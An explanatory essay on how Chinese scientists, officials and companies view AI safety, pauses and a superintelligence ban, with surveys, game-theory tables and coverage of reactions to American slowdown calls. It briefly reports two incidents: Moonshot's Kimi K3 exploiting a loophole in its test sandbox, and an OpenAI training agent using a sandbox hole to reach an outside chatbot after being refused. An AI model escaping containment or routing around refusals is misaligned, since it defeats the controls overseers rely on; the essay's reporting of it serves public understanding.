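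Some of the scientists, including Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, have since gone beyond the consensus by supporting the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*, this wider campaign aimed to have governments agree on binding limits by 2026.

Governments have moved more slowly than the scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders had signaled concern about safety but that their immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. In September 2026 the United States and China proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The proposal resembles the incident reporting that the scientists had recommended in Venice two years earlier, but it would not forbid either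 country to build an AI system that crosses a red line.

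## Do Chinese scientists want superintelligence slowed or banned?

A few Chinese scientists want superintelligence slowed or banned. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have signed a call to prohibit it until scientists agree that it will be safe. Zeng Yi has asked developers to "slow down a bit". Huang Tiejun signed a call for a pause in 2023 but later said he would rather strengthen defenses. Gao Wen, his co-author on the 2021 paper about the dangers of AGI, doesn't want restrictions that hold development back. The red lines of 2024 don't settle the question, since a developer could respect all five without slowing down.

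### The three open letters

| Letter | What the signatories ask for | Signatories from China |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | All AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Zeng Yi; Alfonso Ngan (University of Hong Kong); Huang Tiejun, according to Logogram |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan, Zhang Jianyi |
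| Superintelligence statement, 22 October 2025 | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter said it was not calling for a stop to AI development in general. No leading laboratory paused.

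By early May 2023, 27,565 people had signed. The Future of Life Institute published a sample of the most prominent names, which includes Zeng and the materials scientist Ngan. Huang isn't in the sample, so the evidence that he signed is less direct, which matters a little because some early names were false. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organizers admit that people maliciously added others to the list before its official release, but say that the names at the top are genuine.

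The extinction statement is one sentence long and includes no call to slow AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and kept building more powerful models. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) lists Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, among more than 370 signatories at the launch. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Alvin Wang Graylin, the China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC.

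Only the 2025 statement calls for a prohibition. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the first roughly 800 people to sign. The newspaper named a selection of famous signatories, so other scientists from China may have signed too. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* later passed 71,000 signatures.

In the organizers' release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell, who signed the call, describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell is right that developers could end the prohibition by meeting its conditions, but they might never meet the first, which requires a "broad" scientific consensus. Zeng has said that nobody will ever build a mathematically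 safe AI, and the consensus would have to include at least some scientists who agree with him.

The second condition doesn't specify whose buy-in counts. The organizers released the statement with a poll conducted only in the United States, where 64 percent of respondents thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A Chinese signatory could fairly ask how anyone would measure the public's buy-in in China.

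### What Zeng Yi asked for in People's Daily

On 9 January 2026 People's Daily published Zeng's conversation with its commentator Peng Fei under a neutral headline, "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence" (为何全球关注超级人工智能). The English version of 12 February has a more pointed headline, "Better slow than sorry". In a note introducing it, China Daily described the 2025 statement as a call for a temporary "prohibition" that some scientists supported, but did not say whether Zeng had signed the statement.

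Zeng thinks developers should build safety into a superintelligence's "genes" and shouldn't lower its guardrails for fear that they would make it less capable. He also wants to prevent an arms race. He thinks one country might create the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for all humanity would take global collaboration. He asks for an effective international institution to coordinate this, and says countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development "in the absence of rules". He concludes that developers should "slow down a bit" and get the groundwork for safety right first, because haste could lead to a situation that nobody can reverse.

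In the English version, Zeng doesn't propose a ban or say how long a delay should last, which experiments should stop, or whether China should slow down if the United States doesn't. Even a one-month delay to a model could count as slowing down "a bit". His remark about the absence of rules goes further, and a strict reader could take it to mean that nobody should build superintelligence until there are rules for it. The word "reckless" weakens this, because developers believe they are being careful.

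### Zeng and Xue in Washington

Zeng was blunter in April, when he and Xue Lan spoke at Senator Bernie Sanders's meeting. According to MIRI, he told the audience that there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept "safe enough not to bring catastrophic risk to humans", and no practical way to do it. If he is right, developers don't meet the first condition of the 2025 statement. One of the meeting's two North American speakers was Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organized that statement.

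Even so, the four speakers emphasized international cooperation most. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG, they compared the task to Cold War nuclear arms control. That comparison supports limits more than a ban, since the main treaties between Washington and Moscow left both sides with thousands of warheads.

Xue complained that existing agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He proposed "safe zones", in which American and Chinese researchers would develop safety technology, monitor risks together and work towards recognizing each other's standards. He also argued that the real competition is over who can develop the most capable and safest systems, but he doesn't seem to have asked anyone to develop AI more slowly.

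Xue also recommended China's "learning-by-doing" approach to regulation, in which officials began with broad principles, moved on to basic regulations and then wrote more specific rules as the technology changed. This approach is sensible for products whose faults can be repaired. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, officials can tighten the rule and the company can change the chatbot. But regulators would get no second attempt after a permanent loss of control. Xue has warned of a critical line past which the danger would be uncontrollable. His method is safe only if regulators stop developers well before that line, and they would have to do so without the experience the method relies on.

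### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

In a mid-2025 interview, Huang said the pause letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible. OpenAI had launched several other major models in the meantime, including its first reasoning model, o1, and there were many signs that it was holding back the name GPT-5 for fear of disappointing people.

When asked in the same interview whether work on capability and work on safety contradict each other, Huang said that people shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. The Chinese word for "contradiction" (矛盾) is literally "spear-shield". It comes from an old story about a merchant who boasted that his spear could pierce any shield and his shield could stop any spear.

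The pause and the shields are compatible policies. The letter called for laboratories to spend the six months on safety, so Huang could have supported the pause as a chance for the shield makers to catch up. Logogram concedes that a six-month pause may not count as blunting the spear, though it is certainly a break in sharpening it.

The principles behind the letter and Huang's later answer are harder to reconcile. The letter demands that developers build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive. That would mean holding off whenever safeguards aren't ready, which Huang's answer seems to rule out. He gave no sign of having changed his mind about the letter, so he may not have seen a conflict.

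His comparison to a spear and shield also fits some dangers better than others. It works when the attackers are other people, as when a bank uses AI to find the flaws in its software before criminals do. But if people lose control of an AI system, the threat is the system itself. The defenders would probably need an AI about as capable as that system, and it might have the same fault.

Huang has also called for investing as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted that this was realistic. If his doubt is justified, defenses against those risks will keep falling behind AI development, which is a good argument for another pause.

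### The argument for slowing down

Much like the two Future of Life Institute letters, Zeng argues that errors with a superintelligence may be irreversible and that making it safe may take longer than making it capable.

When a catastrophe would be permanent, even a small reduction in its risk is worth a long delay. Suppose a superintelligence would benefit people for 100 years unless it caused a permanent catastrophe at the start. A one-year delay would lose one of those years, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. If people could repair the damage in five years, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 20 points. These figures are invented and leave out people who would die during the wait of diseases superintelligence could have cured, but they show why Zeng and the drafters worry more about this technology than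 about others.

The premise about timing depends on forecasts. Hardin's release for the 2025 statement cites leading experts who expect superintelligence in less than ten years, while Zeng has said that giving it reasons to protect people may take decades. If superintelligence would take 10 years at the present pace and making it safe would take 30, developers would have to slow to a third of that pace for safety to be ready in time. Slowing by a tenth would gain about one year. Zeng's estimate therefore supports a policy much closer to the prohibition than to slowing down "a bit".

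One serious objection to a slowdown is that safety research needs capable systems to study. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, couldn't test how agents pick up unsafe habits from their own memories until agents had memories. If a delay slowed safety work as much as capability work, it would gain nothing. But researchers are far from understanding the models they already have, so they could do a great deal of safety work before they needed more powerful ones.

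### Chinese reactions to the American calls of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies asked the US government for rules to slow AI development. On 8 September Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The Chinese newspaper Global Times covered their warning without ridicule and noted that the researchers did not consider the threat imminent (translated in Cowhig 2026, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*).

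The reaction was much harsher after 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. But Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry publicly criticized the essay.

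Global Times then printed several attacks. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that the executives wanted to protect their market dominance, and pointed out that their companies were still adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a fair reason to doubt the executives' sincerity, but it has less bearing on whether a slowdown is wise, since a rule can be good even if it benefits the companies that call for it.

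The Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, argued that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who reject a moratorium share the aim of containing China. By that reasoning, almost any American policy on the pace of AI development would seem to count as containment.

Others were milder. The experts in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) criticized Washington's fixation on winning, arguing that a winner couldn't escape AI's risks either and that countries had to cooperate. They agreed with Amodei that the danger is real and shared, but did not go as far as agreeing to slow down. A 2026 report from Fudan University also treats superintelligence as a risk to human existence. It proposes an ethical contract between people and robots, under which a machine would suspend a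 disputed decision until people had settled it. This would pause individual machines without slowing the industry.

The most direct refusal to slow down came from Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI strategy, who told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount." Citing the South China Morning Post, Faisal (2026) adds in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that the Chinese experts who rejected the American calls still favored safety measures and global cooperation. Gao's position is consistent with his 2021 paper, which didn't recommend a pause.

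The best Chinese objection to Amodei's plan is that American laboratories would slow down while export controls kept Chinese ones from catching up, so China would be agreeing to stay second. Japan made a similar bargain in 1922, when it agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of America's or Britain's, and abandoned it in the 1930s. Amodei has probably also made it harder for Chinese scientists who agree with him about the danger to argue for a slowdown, because they now risk sounding like advocates of American chip policy.

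### Could anyone check?

Even under fairer terms, each country would still wonder whether the other was keeping to them. The 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify one. Its most useful suggestion was that regulators track large pools of computing power. The largest training runs need data centers full of specialized chips, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

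Counting chips has limits. An inspector has to decide before training starts, but "more powerful than GPT-4" describes a finished model. Computing power is only a rough measure of capability, and it becomes less accurate as better methods produce the same capability with fewer chips. Inspectors would also have to look abroad, because a company can rent a data center in another country, as Amodei's complaint about remote access implies.

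A ban on superintelligence would be even harder to check, because its supporters haven't settled what it covers. The statement's page defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the organizers' release requires only "most" of them. A system that significantly outperformed everyone on 60 percent of tasks would be illegal under only the second definition. A system might also cross either threshold by improving its own software on chips that inspectors had already counted.

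But inspection doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose each country gives 4 points to racing ahead while the other slows down, 3 to both slowing, 2 to both racing and 1 to slowing alone. Without inspection, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 although both would prefer 3. Suppose inspectors can catch violations early enough for the other country to start racing again. A country caught cheating then gets 2 instead of 4, so cheating is better on average than slowing down together only if the inspectors miss more than half of all violations. The shared risk monitoring that Xue proposed in Washington could be a first step towards such inspection.

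If a single missed violation could produce a machine that nobody controls, a country that kept its promise would want much better odds of detecting violations. But the country that cheated would lose too, and would not gain its 4 points. A government that believed Zeng's warnings would therefore have little reason to cheat, but one that thought them exaggerated would still see an undetected violation as a win.

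## Why do other Chinese AI leaders say that not developing AI is the greatest insecurity?

On 30 March 2023 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 Security Group, rejected the call for a six-month pause in AI training. Although he worked in security, he said he firmly believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development", as quoted in Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). Liu's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (2023) reports that he made the remark on the social media platform Weibo. Zhou expected GPT to start a new industrial revolution and wanted China to catch up. He thought it was too early to worry about the risks because Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4.

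Zhou's remark is a close variant of a Chinese slogan, 不发展是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes it as a long-standing Communist Party phrase that scholars and policy advisers often use when they discuss AI, so Zhou probably didn't coin it.

In October 2026 the news outlet Caixin used almost the same words, 不发展才是最大的不安全, in the headline of an interview with Gong Ke, executive director of a Chinese institute for AI development strategy. The headline begins with a condition missing from the slogan, that AI development must go together with safety. *对话龚克* (徐, 2026) summarizes Gong as saying that people can't stand still until they have absolute safety. He wants rules to adapt quickly and engineers to build ethical principles into their designs.

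Gao Wen and Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, have argued for continued or faster development without using the slogan. Zhou himself soon became less relaxed about the risks. By March 2024 he was calling AI's security problems "significant dangers" and planning to propose regulation at China's annual political meetings, according to a China Daily interview that 360 reposted.

### Development and security in official language

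The slogan is more persuasive in Chinese than in English because 安全 means both safety and security. A country that depends on foreign technology lacks 安全, and so does a country that has lost control of its AI. A speaker can switch between these problems without changing the word, even though they may call for opposite policies.

The slogan also echoes the official idea of "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), under which planners are supposed to pursue the two together. In *理论视野下的安全与发展*, the Peking University scholar Jie Dalei treats October 2020 as an important date in the idea's history, when the party's Central Committee made it part of the guiding thought for economic and social development in the next five-year plan. At the end of 2021 the Politburo reviewed a national security strategy that called for a "new security pattern", which Jie reads as the counterpart of the economic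 planners' "new development pattern".

Jie describes three possible relations between development and security, and in one of them each is the basis of the other. Anyone who says that not developing is the greatest insecurity relies on only half of that relation, that security needs development. Yao Xu, a policy scholar at Fudan University, covers both halves in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), writing that risks could "spiral out of control" if innovation runs ahead of governance and that bad governance could stifle innovation. A Chinese scientist who wants stricter safety rules can therefore appeal to the same official idea as Zhou.

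American export controls strengthened the argument for developing AI. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) explains that the controls restricted Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's best chips and made Huawei the main domestic supplier of computing equipment for training advanced AI. Huawei still can't make enough to meet Chinese demand. Its chairman has said that China must become self-sufficient in chips, according to 信報財經新聞's *華為:中國發展水平不足以遭遇類似美國前沿風險* (2026).

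Chinese engineers now list dependence on foreign suppliers among the security risks of AI. *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究* (王, 龚 et al., 2026) names five challenges for the country's computing power, including insecure supply chains and software that relies heavily on others. It recommends making the industry "independent and controllable" (自主可控). *大语言模型对国家安全的挑战与应对* (莫, 2024) recommends the same response to the threats that language models pose to data, culture and social stability.

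可控 in that phrase means that China controls the technology and no foreign government can cut it off, not that people can direct and stop the machine. A model that runs entirely on Chinese chips would be 可控 in this sense, but people might still be unable to direct or stop it.

### What development is supposed to protect

Fear of stronger powers is one reason to develop AI quickly. Sheehan judged in 2024 that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI safety. The worry about falling behind makes sense. If a hostile state's AI found one new flaw a day in the software of a power grid, and engineers without comparable AI needed a week to repair each one, then after a month they would have repaired four flaws and about 26 would still be open. Engineers whose own AI repaired one flaw a day would keep up.

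The example also supports the argument that safety tools come from capability. In China Daily (2024), Zhou said that traditional methods can't deal with AI-enhanced cyberthreats and that defenders must use AI too. In May 2025 he called this 以模制模, "using models to control models". He wanted specialized security models to protect companies whose AI agents might send an important email by mistake or halt a production line, according to 环球网's *2025上合组织论坛* (2025). Zhou's company sells such a model, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Huang Tiejun, who has no such product, made a similar point in his argument for stronger shields.

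Zhou's method is sound when the guard is reliable and the threat is a criminal or an ordinary malfunction. It is less sound against a superintelligence, because a guard capable enough to watch one would itself need watching. The argument also supports only some kinds of development, since a government could fund better security models without rushing to train a more powerful general model.

Poverty and lost growth are dangers too. If a diagnostic system saves 1,000 lives a year but kills 50 people through its mistakes, delaying it for a year to look for those mistakes results in 950 more deaths. Doctors can find many of the mistakes while using it. For limited, repairable harms like these, Zhou and Gong have a strong case against waiting for perfect safety.

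Yao Xu extends the concern about growth to developing countries, many of which lack the money, experts and infrastructure to build AI. The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping them in July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors. But poor countries don't necessarily gain from an AI race. Nicolas Miailhe, a French specialist in AI governance, heard their representatives express great anxiety about the race shortly before he spoke at a forum in Xiong'an in October 2026. He told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that some African governments are still building power grids and already feel they have to catch up in AI. He concluded that the race should slow down, partly to give people time to work out how to share the benefits.

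### Eric Xu's advice to speed up

The remaining argument is that people can't understand a danger until they reach it. Eric Xu made it on 17 September 2026 at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, five days after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down. When a journalist asked what Huawei thought of the American calls to slow down, Xu answered that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers can't. He thought Chinese developers might have to "speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too.

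Xu didn't dismiss the American warnings. He said "maybe" and "may" throughout, and added that China needs to balance driving AI development with managing its risks. Huawei later published its own record of the exchange. *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Xu also said most Chinese models are open source, which makes their progress relatively transparent, and that Chinese developers might feel as the Americans do once they catch up. Xu has a commercial interest in faster development because Huawei sells the equipment for it, although the company has more orders than it can fill and hardly needs to increase demand.

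His premise has some support outside Huawei. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because AI is advancing faster there (quoted in Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Some dangers do appear only in capable systems. For example, a model that can't write working code won't break out of a test environment.

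But Chinese developers have already encountered some of these dangers. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that calls the behavior of AI agents "untrustworthy". Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, according to the American company Frontier Security. Thorbecke also reports Qian's view that many people in the West underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

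Chinese developers can also learn from accidents elsewhere. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training had to find the author of a blog post. Its search tool found nothing and the search engines it tried refused it, so it used a hole in its isolated environment to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the highest alarm within 12 minutes, but staff took another two and a half hours to end the training task. OpenAI published a report, and on 1 October China's Science and Technology Daily carried these details in 胡 (2026), *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*. A Chinese engineer who reads the article can look for the same hole in a weaker system. Reading about an accident teaches less than studying the model that caused it, which is a reason for American companies to share more evidence. China doesn't have to build an equally dangerous model before it can learn from the accident.

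Xu's advice also assumes that the first danger people feel will be one they can recover from, as they did from the September incident, and not a permanent loss of control.

### Do the warnings serve foreign interests?

On 14 September 2026, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, answered a question about Amodei's essay by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the passage that helps explain this reply, in which Amodei wrote that China taking the lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the United States and everyone else. The suspicion that he wants to hold China back is correct about his chip policy, because he openly asks for this.

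A year earlier, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University had argued more generally, in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), that countries and companies compete to define AI's risks. When Americans talk about "existential risks" from "frontier models", they draw attention to Silicon Valley's systems and present its companies as both the source of the danger and essential to controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics, which suits their experience as regulators. Dong applies the same analysis to China, whose officials challenge Western dominance by calling AI safety a global public good.

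This explains well why people stress some dangers over others, but it can't show whether a danger is real. A company that sells fire alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Dong accepts this and says that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. The analysis also applies to the slogan itself, because defining insecurity as a lack of development suits people who build AI or sell the equipment for it.

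The charge also doesn't explain the Chinese warnings. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin supported a prohibition on superintelligence almost a year before Amodei's essay, and they have no obvious reason to protect American companies. Two of those companies have also slowed their own work, besides asking others to slow down. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next leading model by at least six weeks, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its work "at a real competitive cost", as Faisal reports. Anthropic used part of its delay to protect its model from theft, which also serves its business, so this is only modest evidence of sincerity.

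Dong asks why humanity can't unite even to survive if the threat from AI is truly existential, and attributes this failure to the contest over definitions. But two governments could agree completely about the danger and still race to develop AI.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries each choose to develop AI fast or slowly. The table gives the average result for one of them, in invented points.

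| What the two countries do | Speed creates no danger | Loss of control leaves both with 0 | Loss of control leaves both with −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| This country goes fast, the other slowly | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| This country goes slowly, the other fast | 2 | 1.6 | −2.4 |
| Both go fast | 6 | 3.6 | −4.4 |

If developing AI quickly creates no danger, not developing it is the greatest insecurity. Each country then does better by going fast whatever the other does, and both do better when both go fast, because AI brings growth and stronger defenses.

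The other two columns include a chance that people lose control of AI, with the same consequences for both countries. The chance is zero if both go slowly, 20 percent if one goes fast and 40 percent if both do. If a loss of control only wipes out what the countries would have gained, each country still does better by going fast. It gets 8 points instead of 5 if the other goes slowly, and 3.6 instead of 1.6 if the other goes fast. So both race and end up with 3.6 points each, although they could have had 5 by both going slowly. Each government would be right to tell its citizens that slowing down alone was dangerous, but by both going fast they would make everyone less secure. Miailhe describes the same trap when he says that if one side refuses limits, others will have little reason to slow down alone.

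In the last column, losing control of AI also destroys things people had before AI, which makes going slowly the better choice whatever the other country does. A government that believed these figures would slow down even without a treaty.

That conclusion depends on how much danger the second racer adds, and a country that is behind can reasonably reply that it adds little. Suppose the United States is racing anyway, and China would raise the chance of disaster only from 20 to 25 percent by racing too. China would then average −0.5 points by going fast and −2.4 by going slowly. With these figures, it should race as long as doing so adds less than about 12 percentage points of danger.

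Xu's advice makes the most sense on that assumption. But the assumption becomes less plausible as China catches up, and even a country that is behind can add danger by frightening the country in the lead. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Donald Trump played down calls for his government to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Faster Chinese progress would give him another reason to reject those calls.

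苏 and 贾 (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn that picturing AI as a new Cold War may oversimplify the world and overlook everyone except the two great powers. Thorbecke cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, so a Chinese government that wanted to slow down would first have to restrain a crowded industry at home. According to 吴 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic掌门人呼吁警惕AI发展过快风险*, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that the AI race is a human choice and not a law of nature, but warned that if everyone fears falling behind, nobody may be able to stop and assess the risks.

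### Chinese scientists who reject the race

Zeng Yi answered the argument for developing AI quickly within weeks of Zhou's remark. In May 2023 he told 沈 (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报, why he had signed the pause letter. He said AI companies were all investing in large models, but few people were discussing how to guard against the risks. He thought generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and he doubted that six months would be enough to prepare.

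If Zeng is right that a country will have only weeks left once it feels the danger, Zhou's two-year gap was a reason to start work on safety at once, because safeguards take time to develop. The gap would also have let Chinese developers study the mistakes of those ahead of them before they could make the same ones.

Zeng and others who share his view deny that they oppose development. *Avoiding catastrophic risks for healthy development of AI* (2023), published by the ethics center he is associated with, defends both the pause letter and the extinction statement as ways to find a steady and healthy path for AI. Zhang Ya-Qin takes a middle position. In March 2024 he said the risks were still manageable but would rise rapidly as AI spread into physical machines and biology. Yicai's *10% of AI budget should be earmarked for risk, Tsinghua professor says* reports that he asked developers to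 spend a tenth of their funds studying risk and to "simultaneously develop and govern".

The two sides met at the Hong Kong forum on 2 December 2026, where Gao called development paramount. Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, and suggested regulating it like civil aviation, where companies innovate under strict safety rules. Market forces are a poor guide to this danger, because a company that lost control of a superintelligence would bear only a tiny part of the damage. The aviation comparison is better, but it supports more delay than Gong seems to want. Regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, and can ground every aircraft of that type after a crash. Miailhe notes that industries such as aviation accept only risks far below 1 percent, while some leading AI scientists put the risk of catastrophe from AI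 at 20 percent.

As an exception to his rule, Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. This would cover a self-improving superintelligence and perhaps some of the research that leads to one. Regulators would have to recognize such a system before it acted. Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, warned that the companies behind the world's leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the boundaries they had set for it.

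## How widely are these worries shared in China, and how should public statements be read?

A few senior, well-connected Chinese scientists warn about superhuman AI. Surveys suggest that many other people in China see the same danger, but most of them still want development to continue. Research on AI safety has grown quickly, though much of it concerns present-day models. Public statements by scientists and companies are an imperfect guide to what they think, because they can't easily say some things in China.

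### What the surveys found

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) is based on 1,032 valid replies collected between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence. The second column covers a small group of respondents with honors from BAAI or China's main AI and computing societies.

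| Question about strong AI | All who said yes | Honored experts who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Should people develop it? | 77% | 79% |
| Does it pose an existential risk to humans? | 68% | 72% |
| Can it coexist harmoniously with humans? | 69% | 69% |

If everyone answered the first two questions, at least 45 percent of respondents thought both that strong AI threatens human existence and that people should develop it anyway. In China, then, the same person often worries about extinction and wants progress. These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because respondents could answer yes to the second question whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 90 percent. Respondents also had no way to say that they wanted AGI but feared superintelligence.

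When Zeng and Sun asked people to describe the risks in their own words, the most common answer was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. So the scientists' central worry was already familiar to this group in 2021. But the respondents were not typical of China's population. The researchers posted the questionnaire online and shared it on the messaging service WeChat, and about 29 percent of respondents worked in AI. People interested in the subject were presumably more likely to answer.

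The experts' figures come from only about 60 people, so their higher rate of concern about extinction is a difference of two or three people. Among all respondents, people in AI were less convinced of the risk than people outside the field.

Zeng and Sun's data don't support their further conclusion that Chinese respondents expect strong AI later than researchers abroad do. They compared a foreign survey that gave a definite year, 2109, with the 89 percent of their own respondents who chose any date at all, including the open-ended "after 2120". That 89 percent measures only how many people expected strong AI eventually. The answers are also out of date. About a fifth of the honored experts thought that autonomous AI would reach at most the level of a fruit fly by 2030.

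A newer survey, of students at elite universities in 2024, found less worry. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, 80 percent agreed that AI will do more good than harm, and only 7.5 percent thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. According to another write-up of the same *Survey*, the students leaned against a worldwide six-month pause. About 49 percent worried little or not at all about AI, and 31 percent were concerned. The question about worry came from a survey of American adults, 72 percent of whom worried little or not at all. The Chinese students were therefore more worried than the American adults, though students probably think about AI more than most adults do.

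The students also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics, according to a third version of the *Survey*. This is compatible with Zeng and Sun's 68 percent, because people who agree that AI poses a risk when asked only about AI may still rank it below other risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank similarly accepts that people could lose control of AGI but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it considers loss of control unlikely in the near term.

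Neither survey covers the general public. *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, in Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, warned against sweeping claims of Chinese enthusiasm for AI. It cited a 2019 world poll in which 20 percent of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" about AI, and another survey in which only 17 percent of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30 percent of Americans.

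Optimism about AI may also reflect trust in the government more than a belief that the danger is low. In The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, some parents said they let their children use AI toys because they believed the state would not permit harmful ones. That trust could disappear quickly after a serious accident.

### How much research there is

By mid-2026 Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, three or four times as many as in early 2024. The figure comes from Concordia AI's database, as cited in *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The host, Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July, guesses that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred a month. That range is too wide to show whether China is almost level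 or far behind.

The count is a weaker measure of research on superhuman AI than it might seem. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counts work on watermarks, deepfake detection and resistance to attack as well as alignment. The count leaves out papers on smaller models, so it would exclude the grid experiments by Zeng's group. The total may also have risen partly because Chinese researchers were publishing more about AI in general.

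In a comment on Logogram, a reader reported searching CSET's map of scientific papers and finding only eight clusters of AI safety research in which more than 10 percent of the papers were Chinese. Half of the clusters the reader listed concerned attacks on AI systems and hidden backdoors. This is a rough measure of China's share, based on one person's quick search, but it agrees with Concordia AI's judgment in 2024 that Chinese work on robustness was strong.

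China's AI safety researchers include established scientists. In 2024 Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups, each with at least one senior researcher who had guided three or more papers. In eight of them, a leading safety researcher had won or been nominated for a major conference prize, or ranked among the most cited 2 percent in the field. Most of the groups were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, and one was at Microsoft Research Asia.

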